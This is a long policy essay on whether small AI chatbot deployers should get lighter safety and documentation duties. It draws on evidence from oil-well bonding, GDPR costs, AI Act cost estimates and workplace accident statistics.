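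Two things limit how far Kaplow's result applies to chatbots. First, his model concerns harm to outsiders, whereas a medicines chatbot mostly harms its own users, who also benefit from using it. He suggests, as a very rough approximation, treating the part of the risk that customers underestimate as if it fell on outsiders. Second, people who lose one chatbot will ask their questions elsewhere. If Firm B's customers moved to another unchecked chatbot, the $25,000 of harm would still occur.

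### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Relying on lawsuits instead of required checks fails when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would have a financial reason to run every check worth running, but a firm that can't pay does not. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell, a legal scholar and economist, analysed it in a 1986 article of that name.

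A firm with $200,000 in assets that causes a $2 million loss can pay only a tenth of it, and the victims or the public bear the rest. Because a firm cannot lose more than its assets, it has little reason to care about losses beyond that amount.

Suppose the chance of such a loss is 5% a year, and a precaution costing $20,000 would halve it. The precaution would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year. But it would save the firm only 2.5% of $200,000, or $5,000, so a firm that considered only its own finances would not take it.

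Firm A's harms would be smaller but more frequent. At $50,000 each, its 15 expected cases a year would cost $750,000. If it had $200,000 in assets, four successful claims would exhaust them, and many victims would never sue. The firm would also lose its future profits if it went bankrupt, so it has some further reason to be careful, but a start-up that expects to fail anyway may give little weight to that loss.

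Kaplow adds that fines are weak for the same reason and that small firms tend to have less of a reputation to lose. Not having to pay for harm also gives them an unearned cost advantage over firms that do. He finds it ironic that the law often exempts the firms least able to pay, since inability to pay is a standard argument for regulating firms in advance.

This is an argument against lighter conduct duties for firms with few assets. It has little bearing on headcount itself, since a start-up with twelve employees and $100 million from investors can pay compensation for a great deal of harm.

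### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on the judgment-proof problem comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from polluting groundwater or leaking methane. If the operator goes bankrupt before doing so, the state has to deal with the "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to have financial backing for such costs. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) describes this backing as private insurance against damage that a firm's own assets could not cover, with premiums that reflected the firm's finances and safety record.

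*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened next. Each operator had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that had a bond with similar firms that did not yet have one. Most of the following figures come from the paper's *Online Appendix*.

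| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| All firms leaving the industry in the rollout year | Up by about 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving | 28.3%, compared with 16.5% the year before |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving | 7.1%, compared with 7.0% the year before |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |
| Wells orphaned by departing firms | Down from about 16 a month to about 3 |
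| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% after comparison with Louisiana |

According to the American Economic Association, violations fell among small drillers but showed no meaningful change among large ones. Some small firms became more careful, but many cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This is close to what the theory predicts if small firms had been taking risks they could not pay for.

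Boomhower estimates that the average orphan well causes about $120,000 of damage, mainly through the risk to groundwater, so thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would prevent nearly $19 million of damage a year. Boomhower cautions that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions.

The findings on exits and orphan wells are fairly convincing, since neighbouring Louisiana had no similar jump at the time. The blowout figures are less convincing. Many records could not be reliably matched to particular operators, so the figures are statewide monthly counts and cannot show whether small firms caused the fall.

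Bonding did not solve the problem permanently. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells at a record $202 million. One reason may be that bonds are often too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

Companies can also pass a liability on to a firm with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms, and that owners were less likely to plug a well after a transfer. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that the study covered hundreds of thousands of transfers in four states from 1992 to 2023. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000,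 according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a seller can avoid a large expense. A large company could similarly license a risky chatbot to a small firm, and would have more reason to do so if the law exempted the small firm from safety duties. There is no evidence yet that this is common.

The basic incentive should be the same for AI deployers, because it depends on a firm's assets rather than its industry, but the size of the effect may be very different. The smallest fifth of firms in Boomhower's study each had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, which is tiny even for a small business. Insurers in that study also had operators' safety records. An insurer asked to cover Firm A's chatbot would have much less information, and might charge more than a careful firm with little cash could afford. A chatbot operator can also move its business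 abroad, which an oil producer with wells in Texas cannot do.

### Competition and innovation

Another argument for exemptions is that they protect competition, and it applies largely regardless of a particular check's benefits. A $60,000 check costs Firm A 2 cents per conversation, but it would cost a competitor with 300 million conversations only 0.02 cents per conversation. If every deployer has to run the check, the biggest one gains an advantage, and some small ones may close or never start. Customers could end up with fewer chatbots to choose from and higher prices.

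Some evidence suggests that regulation in general reduces the number of small firms. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards compared US industries using a database of federal regulations. A 10% increase in the restrictions on an industry was associated with a fall of about 0.5% in its number of small firms. They found no significant relationship with the number of large firms. The correlation is modest and does not show that regulation caused the fall. The count of restrictions also does not measure whether the firms that disappeared were safe.

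Large firms might support expensive rules to burden their smaller rivals, but Bradford calls the evidence for this limited and mixed. He also treats the effect on small competitors as secondary, since large firms pay less per unit for machinery and distribution too, and economists don't usually ask the government to compensate small firms for that. In his view, an exemption is efficient only if it increases the rule's net benefit.

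Bickerdyke and Lattimore take competition more seriously but set conditions. Lighter rules for small firms are more likely to help if uniform rules would leave a few large firms able to raise prices, or if large firms do not offer a close substitute for what the small ones sell. The second condition might apply to some fine-tuned chatbots, such as one that answers medical questions in a language the large companies serve badly, but it would not apply to one that does much the same as ChatGPT.

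Another weakness of the innovation argument is that most small firms are not innovative start-ups. Bickerdyke and Lattimore report that in Australia in 1994–95, 8% of firms with fewer than 20 employees were undertaking innovative activities, compared with 34% of firms with 500 or more. ITIF's *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018) proposes that Congress direct regulatory relief to businesses less than two years old instead of small ones. That would fit the innovation argument better. But a new firm's chatbot also has a short safety record, so an exemption based on age would make most sense for paperwork.

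Lighter rules for small firms can also discourage them from growing. The Cato Institute notes that costs which rise with a firm's size encourage firms to stay below an efficient scale, while costs which fall with size favour large firms over new competitors.

How much this matters depends on the size of the cost difference. Bickerdyke and Lattimore estimated the average small Australian firm's disadvantage at around 1% of turnover, and thought it unlikely to affect competition significantly. Firm A's disadvantage could be larger. If it charged 50 cents a conversation, a $60,000 check would take 4% of its revenue, although the check would prevent harm worth five times its cost.

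## What compliance costs firms of different sizes

Some compliance costs don't depend on how much business a firm does. A rule takes as long to read at a firm with ten customers as at one with ten million, and an impact assessment for the same kind of chatbot takes about as long to write. If complying costs a fixed amount F a year, plus α for each unit of sales S, the cost per unit is

The best American data mostly show small firms spending less on compliance for their size than large firms do, although fixed costs should make them spend more. This doesn't refute the argument about fixed costs, because the data record actual spending, and a firm spends nothing on a rule that exempts it or that it ignores. European data protection law is a better test because it has exempted very few firms in practice, and there is some sign that small firms do spend more for their size under it.

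### Inferring compliance work from occupations

Companies rarely keep a separate account of what regulation costs them. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated it from the jobs people do. They started with O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each American occupation, 22 on average. Of its 19,636 tasks, they classed 829 as related to regulation and weighted each by how clearly it concerned compliance. This gave them a compliance share for every occupation. The highest, for compliance officers, was only 34%, partly because the database also lists many other tasks for them.

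They then applied these shares to a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces, using data from 2002 to 2014. A firm's compliance cost, as a percentage of its wage bill, is

100 × Σ (compliance share of an occupation × wages paid to that occupation) ÷ total wages

Suppose a firm has a wage bill of $1 million and pays one compliance officer $80,000. If nobody else has any compliance tasks, the firm's figure is 2.7%. The average firm's figure was 1.34%, or 3.33% on a broader definition that included tax work. The measure also tracked changes in regulation. It rose sharply for credit card issuers after Congress tightened the rules on them in 2009, and fell for oil and gas producers after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental regulation.

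The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declines. At the peak, it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern within industries and states, and when they followed the same firms over time. It was weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail.

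The decline above 500 employees is consistent with fixed costs. Big firms can afford specialists who do compliance work for the whole company, and specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Fixed costs don't explain the rise up to 500 employees.

### Why costs look low at the smallest firms

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions and lighter rules for small firms. To test this, they separated the compliance tasks firms spent more on when federal agencies added requirements from those they spent more on when agencies hired more regulatory staff. Spending on the first group of tasks accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those near the peak. They found no sizable role for differences in enforcement.

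The finding about exemptions is convincing, but the one about enforcement is less so. Suppose the law requires a five-person workshop to keep a register of chemicals, and the workshop doesn't keep one because no inspector has ever visited. Keeping a register would probably count as a task that responds to requirements, so the method would treat the missing spending as an effect of lighter rules when the cause was lax enforcement. An agency's staff numbers also don't show which firms it inspects. Some of the low spending at very small firms may therefore be non-compliance.

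In either case, low spending at exempt firms doesn't mean the rules would be cheap for them. Lawmakers may have exempted them because the rules would have been expensive. The inverted U therefore doesn't show whether a 12-person AI deployer could afford the same duties as a large one.

The estimates also leave out some costs that probably matter more at small firms. The wage survey does not cover the self-employed or the owners of unincorporated businesses, so it misses the compliance work they do themselves. Trebbi and colleagues also used 14 million job advertisements to check whether people in the same occupation do more compliance work at small firms. They found that demand for compliance skills was highest at firms with around 800 employees, but job advertisements also leave out the work owners do.

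Spending on outside lawyers, accountants and consultants is missing too. Trebbi and colleagues consider this a minor omission, because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But these are industry-wide averages, and a firm of four is much more likely to pay an accountant by the hour than to employ a compliance officer. Even so, counting outside advice would fully close the gap between the smallest firms and those near the peak only if it made up about a third of compliance spending at the smallest firms and none at firms near the peak. Counting it would probably make compliance costs rise less steeply with size among smaller firms, but they would still rise.

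Another estimate shows the reverse. Crain and Crain (2014), cited in *Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2023), put the annual cost of federal regulation at $11,724 per employee for firms with fewer than 50 employees and $9,083 for firms with more than 100. They wrote for the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, and derived much of the national total from a statistical comparison of countries rather than from firms' records. Their figure is meant to include lost output as well as compliance work, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The study based on actual jobs and wages is better evidence of what firms pay staff for compliance work.

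Firm A would probably score close to zero on this measure however much safety work it did, because it employs engineers and a pharmacist, and few of the tasks listed for either occupation concern regulation. The method is therefore likely to miss most of the testing that a small AI deployer does, so a survey of AI compliance costs would have to ask firms directly.

### What manufacturers spend on pollution control

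Such a survey exists for environmental rules. The Census Bureau asked American manufacturers in most years from 1974 to 1994, and again in 1999 and 2005, how much they spent running their pollution controls. In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) matched the answers to data on each plant's output and employment, for a total of 321,526 observations, each covering one plant in one year. Two of the three worked for the EPA, which wrote many of the rules.

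Many of the plants reported spending nothing at all.

| Employees at the plant | Plants reporting no spending |
|---|---|
| 1–49 | 51% |
| 50–99 | 31% |
| 100–249 | 21% |
| 250–499 | 14% |
| 500–999 | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 5% |

The results depend on how to interpret plants that reported spending nothing on pollution control. A small furniture workshop, for example, might have no pollution to control, or it might have costs it didn't report. Becker and colleagues ran one model that took every zero as true and another that assumed the zeros included unreported spending, and they expect the truth to lie in between. Plants with at least 1,000 employees spent $1.92 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50 in the first model, and $5.49 more in the second. These estimates compare plants in the same industry, state and year. When they also accounted for a plant's age and whether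 its owner had other plants, the range fell to $1.34 to $4.41.

The pattern also applies to firms. Plants owned by companies with several plants spent more than otherwise similar plants that were their company's only one.

Becker and colleagues conclude that lighter rules, lighter enforcement or both more than offset any disadvantage small plants face from fixed costs. By contrast, Crain and Crain estimated in 2010 that environmental rules cost small businesses almost five times as much per employee as large ones. The economist Harrington had already called an earlier claim in the same series, that pollution control is cheaper on a large scale, "utterly without foundation".

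Older research is more divided. Pashigian (1984) found that environmental regulation in the 1970s left industries with fewer, larger plants, and concluded that small plants had struggled to compete. Evans (1986) replied that, in more detailed figures, pollution control cost more per employee at larger plants in 375 of 403 industries. But Dean, Brown and Stango (2000) found that fewer small businesses started up in industries with high pollution control costs.

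These findings are easier to reconcile if regulation mainly burdens newcomers. American environmental rules are often stricter for new plants than for existing ones, and a survey of existing plants misses businesses that never opened. Becker and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. It also applies to AI because many small deployers are start-ups, and a survey in 2028 would miss those deterred by compliance costs.

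The pollution figures are mostly a poor guide to the cost of AI safety duties. Much of the spending on pollution control goes to fuel, materials and labour, which grow with production, and a small plant usually has little pollution to treat. A chatbot with few users, by contrast, needs nearly the same set of test questions as one with millions. But in both cases, exemptions and light enforcement can affect what small firms actually spend more than fixed costs do.

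### A GDPR exemption that excuses few firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Its Article 30 requires only that an organisation keep a written record of what personal data it uses, why, who receives them and, where possible, how long it will store them.

Article 30(5) of the GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health information or criminal convictions. A bakery that pays four employees every month is doing more than occasional processing. The EU's data protection authorities confirmed in 2018 that a small firm must record such processing, but can leave out anything it does only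 occasionally. Very few firms are completely exempt, because hardly any business does only occasional processing.

The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, explains that in May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit for the record-keeping exemption to 750 employees. Firms below the limit would have to keep records only of processing likely to result in a *high* risk. In June 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on a higher limit of 1,000 employees, in a text set out in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). Under that text, a firm below the limit that does some high-risk processing has to record only that processing. Firms below the limit must still keep records if they need a data protection officer because their main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

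Parliament approved the package in November 2026. The Council still had to formally approve it, so the 250-employee rule remained in force, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), a Czech news report of 26 November. The Commission estimates that the package, which also amends several other laws, will save businesses €380 million a year.

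For most small firms, dropping the word "occasional" matters much more than raising the headcount limit. The bakery already had far fewer than 250 employees but will only now get the exemption. Firm A probably won't get it, because its main business is answering health questions from many people. The cleaning company could stop recording its payroll but would probably still have to record how it ranks job applicants. Even with a headcount limit, the new rule covers the small firms whose data processing is most dangerous, which Colorado's abandoned 250-employee proposal for AI would not have done.

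In *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Roccia expects the reform to change "barely anything". Firms will still have to work out whether their processing is high-risk, and many will keep records anyway because they find them useful. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that companies come to understand their own data by keeping records, and that they need this understanding to use AI safely. If Roccia is right, the exemption will save little money and do little damage. AK Europa's objection applies to the firms that do stop keeping records, which are likely to be those that understood their data least to begin with.

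### What happened to businesses after the GDPR

The GDPR gave small firms very little relief, so exemptions can't hide its costs as they do in the American data. But most of the main studies compare firms in Europe with firms elsewhere, or the market before and after the law took effect, and few compare small firms with large ones.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compares the GDPR's effects on large and small firms. It uses company accounts from 61 countries and 34 industries, and estimates each firm's exposure to the GDPR from its industry's sales to the EU. Profits at exposed firms fell by about 8% and sales by 2%. At small technology companies, the fall in profits was almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

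The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing a later version by Frey and Presidente (2024), reports that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1%. A fall in profits also includes both compliance costs and the income a firm loses because it can use less data. An exemption from record-keeping would reduce only the compliance costs, and the study doesn't show how much of the fall they caused.

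In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. They estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

If the GDPR added a fixed cost to every app, we would expect this result, because an app with few users would no longer be worth maintaining. But Janssen and colleagues did not compare apps by the size of the firm behind them. Nearly any app in the store could have European users, so there was no obvious unaffected group to compare them with, and other changes in the store at the time may account for some of the exits. Some of the vanished apps may also have handled data badly, and the law was partly meant to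 remove such apps.

For *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, analytics and similar services. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, rose by 17%. This measure increases when large suppliers gain market share from small ones.

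This study compares large suppliers with small ones, but doesn't measure what compliance cost them. Small suppliers lost customers, perhaps because website owners felt safer with well-known companies. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Something similar could happen with AI if businesses that buy chatbots decide that small vendors are a legal risk. Exempting small vendors from paperwork might then make things worse for them, because they would have less documentation to show nervous customers.

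*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. It finds that European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to similar American firms. It estimates that a 20% increase in the cost of data would have had the same effect. Data are a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by much less, between 0.1% and 0.6% according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The main comparison is between European and American firms, not between small and large ones. The records also cover only one cloud company, so they can't show whether some firms moved their data elsewhere. Storing less personal data was also one of the aims of Europe's privacy law.

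*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the "robust" finding of this research is that the costs fell on small firms and the resulting concentration benefited large ones. That seems too strong, because only Chen, Frey and Presidente directly compare the profits of small and large firms, and the increase in concentration that Johnson and colleagues measured was mostly temporary. The GDPR probably hurt small technology firms more than large ones, but how much more is uncertain.

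The GDPR is still the closest analogy to AI rules, because it affects many of the same firms and also requires assessments, records and changes to software. But an AI law that covered only high-risk uses would affect far fewer businesses. It also would not take away the data that advertisers depend on, and the loss of that data may account for much of the profit lost under the GDPR.

### Cost estimates for AI laws

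Every cost figure for the main AI laws is a forecast. The best-known comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission commissioned while it was drafting the AI Act. The study used the German government's standard tables for paperwork to estimate how long each task would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

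| Requirement | Cost per high-risk AI system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Documents and record-keeping make up only 15% of the total compliance cost, while oversight and accuracy, which are mostly conduct duties, make up 63%. If these figures are roughly right, exempting a small firm from record-keeping alone would not save it much.

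The bigger documentation cost is the quality management system, the set of written procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must follow. Renda and colleagues estimate that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. For the cleaning company, which would be a provider under EU law, maintenance alone would take almost 5% of a €1.5 million turnover. This may be why the final Act lets smaller providers scale the system to their size.

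The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation, ITIF, receives money from technology companies, used these figures to argue against the proposal. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) calculated that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for a single high-risk system. Nearly all of that is the upper estimate for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. Renda and two colleagues replied that many firms already have a quality management system, and that most AI isn't high-risk and would cost nothing extra. Both points are fair, but an exemption would be for small firms that have a high-risk system and no written procedures.

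The figure of €29,277 has another weakness. Renda and colleagues assumed that a typical system costs €170,000 to develop, and for the whole European market they estimated compliance costs at about 17% of spending. This method can't reveal a disadvantage for small firms, because it applies the same percentage to every firm. By this method, a hiring model that cost the cleaning company €10,000 to fine-tune would cost only about €1,700 to bring into compliance. But checking and documenting the model would take about the same time whatever it had cost to make. If the company instead paid the full €29,277, compliance would cost almost three times as much as the model.

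Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, tried to correct this in 2022 for the consultancy Intellera. They modelled a company with 150 employees and about €23 million in revenue that sells AI systems. Applying the Commission study's method to its whole revenue gave a compliance bill of around €4 million a year and work for 71 full-time staff, which they considered hardly feasible. Their own method added up what they thought such a firm would actually buy and do:

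- €146,400 a year for data governance, AI governance and quality management software
- €138,000 for compliance work, assumed to be 4% of research and development spending
- €16,800 for an assessment of conformity with the Act

The total is €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. It would fall to about €229,000 if publicly funded innovation hubs took over some of the work. The figures come from expert consultation and a model company, not from any firm's accounts, and they exclude risk management and the one-off cost of setup.

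Pellegrino and colleagues modelled only one size of firm, but their formula shows how fixed costs would affect firms of other sizes. The software and the assessment cost the same at any revenue, while the compliance work costs 0.6% of revenue if research spending stays at 15%.

| Annual revenue | Fixed costs | Compliance work | Total as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.5 million | €163,200 | €9,000 | 11.5% |
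| €23 million | €163,200 | €138,000 | 1.3% |
| €230 million | €163,200 | €1,380,000 | 0.7% |

The figure for the smallest firm is certainly too high, since that firm would buy a cheaper subscription or use a spreadsheet. The assessment fee may not apply either, because the final Act lets most providers of hiring systems assess conformity themselves. But even with only a quarter of the fixed costs, the smallest firm would pay 3.3% of its revenue, two and a half times the medium-sized firm's share.

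California's official estimate separates small businesses from larger ones. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the state's rules on automated decisions, paid the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research to assess them in 2024, together with proposed rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The whole package would have cost about 52,000 businesses a total of $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency put the initial cost at about $7,000 to $93,000 for a small business and $7,000 to $123,000 for a typical larger one. After that, a small business would pay roughly $19,000 a year and a larger one roughly $26,000.

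So the agency expected a small business to pay about three quarters of what a larger one pays, although its revenue might be a tenth as large or less. Mostly fixed costs would produce this pattern. But the "small" businesses in the estimate are those covered by California's privacy law, and the cleaning company is too small to be covered.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions, mainly by limiting them to systems that replace or largely replace human judgment. Because the rules now covered fewer kinds of system, its staff cut their estimate of the first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million. The changes included no new exemption for small firms.

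Colorado has not published an estimate for its 2026 act. Most of the duties these forecasts cover have yet to start, so figures for actual spending are at least a year or two away. The forecasts may already overestimate the cost of paperwork. The Commission study's €29,277 includes 343 hours of administrative work per system, and a language model can now draft much of the paperwork in an afternoon. Oversight would be harder to hand over to a model, and someone at the firm would still have to know the system well enough to catch errors in the draft.

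## Accident rates at small and large firms

The case for exempting small firms depends partly on how much harm they cause, but there are no statistics on AI accidents by size of deployer. The closest evidence comes from workplace safety in the United States, which has counted deaths and injuries for decades and has given small employers lighter rules for most of that time. This evidence is hard to interpret because, in most industries, small work sites report the fewest injuries per worker but have the most deaths per worker.

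### Size rules in workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces most American workplace safety rules. Its rules on conduct, such as the requirement to put guards on machines, apply to every employer the law covers. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Partial exemption for employers with 10 or fewer employees* also requires even the smallest employer to tell OSHA when an accident at work kills someone, puts an employee in hospital, or causes an employee to lose a limb or an eye. An employer's size does affect its injury record-keeping duties, inspections and fines.

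| Rule | Employers that get relief | What the relief spares them |
|---|---|---|
| Injury log | 10 or fewer employees in the whole company | Keeping the log, unless the government asks for one in writing |
| Inspections in low-hazard industries | 10 or fewer employees | Routine safety inspections |
| Enforcement on farms | 10 or fewer employees outside the family, and no temporary labour camp | All federal enforcement |
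| Fines | Up to 25 employees | 70% of the fine |
| Fines | 26–100 employees | 30% of the fine |
| Fines | 101–250 employees | Up to 10% of the fine |

Keeping an injury log is a documentation duty. The exemption depends on the number of employees in the whole company, so a chain of 40 shops with five workers each has to keep logs.

Congress limits inspections by attaching conditions to OSHA's yearly budget. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024) explains the two conditions that concern small employers, and OSHA still applied them in 2026. One bars routine safety inspections of employers with 10 or fewer employees in "low-hazard" industries, which have a below-average rate of injuries that keep workers from their normal jobs. Using 2023 data, OSHA (2025) put the average at 1.5 per 100 full-time workers.

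OSHA can still inspect these employers for health hazards or imminent dangers. It can also inspect them after a death, an accident that puts two or more employees in hospital, or a complaint from a current employee. If it finds safety violations after a complaint, it can fine the employer only for those that are wilful or that the employer fails to fix.

This exemption leaves some odd gaps. A low-hazard employer with eight workers must report an amputation, but OSHA cannot inspect the workplace based on that report alone. An inspector who learns on arrival that an employer is exempt must leave as soon as possible. If the inspector has already noticed dangers, OSHA still cannot send the employer a letter about them.

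The condition for small farms restricts OSHA much more. The agency cannot investigate a death on an exempt farm, respond to a complaint or give the farmer safety advice. The farmer may still have a legal duty to provide workers with a safe tractor, but federal safety inspectors cannot enforce it.

Most recently, in July 2025, the Department of Labor (2025) extended the 70% reduction in fines from employers with up to 10 employees to those with up to 25. Employers with 11 to 25 employees already received a 60% reduction (Johnson, 2025, *OSHA Expands 70% Penalty Reduction for Small Businesses*), so their fines fell by a quarter. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists the smaller reductions for larger employers. Before any other discounts, a violation that would cost a very large firm $10,000 now costs a firm with 25 employees $3,000 and a firm with 26 employees $7,000.

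Routine inspections are rare for all employers, so being exempt from them is a smaller benefit than it sounds. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, says there are fewer than 2,000 federal and state inspectors, who would need 185 years to visit every workplace once. For most employers, the main threat is an inspection after a complaint or an accident. Small low-hazard employers still face much of that threat, but exempt farms face none of it from federal OSHA.

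### Few recorded injuries, many deaths

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) gives the rates that employers reported for 2023, in cases per 100 full-time workers.

| Employees at the site | All private industry | Health care and social assistance | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 11–49 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
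| 50–249 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 250–999 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 or more | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

On these figures, a worker at a site with 50 to 249 employees is three times as likely to get hurt as one at a site with 10 or fewer. The smallest sites also have the lowest rates within health care and within retail, so the pattern isn't just because small businesses cluster in safe industries.

Deaths show nearly the opposite pattern. The main study is by RAND, an American research organisation. *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) is its short version. The study used OSHA's records of 17,481 deaths at work between 1992 and 2001. The full report gives 8.1 deaths a year per 100,000 workers at manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers, compared with 1.1 at sites with at least 1,000. Sites with one to four workers had the highest rate. An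 earlier study of 14,000 OSHA investigations from 1977 to 1986 found a fourfold difference between the smallest and largest sites.

One possible explanation is that small sites have fewer accidents but more of the deadly kinds. Electric shocks, for example, are much rarer than sprains but far more likely to be fatal. RAND found that electrocutions were somewhat more common at small sites, but calculated that this would add only about 0.1 to a death rate of 4 per 100,000.

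Small sites may also leave more of their injuries out of the records than large sites do. Deaths are harder to leave out than minor injuries such as sprained wrists, so under-reporting should shrink as injuries get worse. California's records fit this pattern. The state requires employers to report deaths and most hospital stays of more than 24 hours. Manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers had 11% of the industry's workers, 18% of its reported hospital cases and 32% of its reported deaths.

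The same numbers could mean that accidents at small sites really are more severe, perhaps because help takes longer to arrive. RAND found that being in a metropolitan area lowered the risk of death by about 40%, but adjusting for location barely changed the effect of size.

### Who keeps the records

The Bureau has tested its own data through interviews with 1,852 private-sector sites that had answered its injury survey for 2013 (Rogers 2020, *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey*). These sites were all legally required to keep a log that year, whatever their size, because the Bureau had picked them for the survey.

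Only 41% of small sites said they kept a record of injuries, compared with 71% of midsized sites and 85% of large ones. Many employers also misunderstood what to record. The interviewers described a worker who sprains an ankle on a Friday and whose doctor recommends two days off, which fall on the weekend. Just over half of the sites recognised this as an injury they had to report. Only a quarter of small sites knew that they should count days off by the calendar rather than by missed shifts, compared with 71% of large ones.

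The results make the low injury rate at small sites look doubtful, although a site without a log doesn't necessarily under-report. A five-person workshop, for example, can probably remember its only accident of the year.

For under-reporting to explain the whole gap, the smallest sites would have to leave out 68% of their injuries if sites with 50 to 249 workers recorded all of theirs, and 77% if the larger sites left out 30%. Comparisons with workers' compensation claims have produced estimates of the overall undercount from 20% to 70%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, while other research concluded that it was small. So under-reporting could explain a good part of the gap, but explaining all of it would require an undercount at small sites near or above the top of that range. Some of the difference is probably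 real. Within health care, for example, staff at a two-doctor practice lift far fewer patients than hospital staff do.

Large employers have their own reasons to keep their reported injuries low. Confined Space, a blog by the former OSHA official Jordan Barab, quotes a trade union report that lists several, including fear of inspection, fear of losing government contracts, and bonuses for low injury rates. In Washington State, large construction sites were among the employers most likely to leave compensated injuries out of the federal survey.

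These errors also affect the law, because OSHA uses the Bureau's injury rates to decide which industries are low-hazard. If the small employers in an industry leave out many of their injuries, the industry looks safer than it is. If its rate then falls below the average, those employers escape routine inspection, and most of them don't have to keep a log that might show the mistake. I expect this to affect only industries near the average, but nobody can tell which ones from the official rates.

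### Small sites and small firms

Most laws that exempt small businesses count the employees of the whole firm, but most accident statistics count the employees at each site. The statistics therefore group an eight-worker branch of a very large bank with an independent eight-worker bakery, though lawmakers who want to help small businesses mean to help only the bakery.

RAND's study is useful because OSHA's inspectors had recorded both numbers for each death. Its size comparisons leave out the 6,739 of 17,481 deaths that occurred in construction, where it is hard to say what counts as a site. They also leave out most road crashes and assaults, which OSHA generally doesn't investigate. The table gives the manufacturing rates that Mendeloff and colleagues published, in deaths per 100,000 workers a year.

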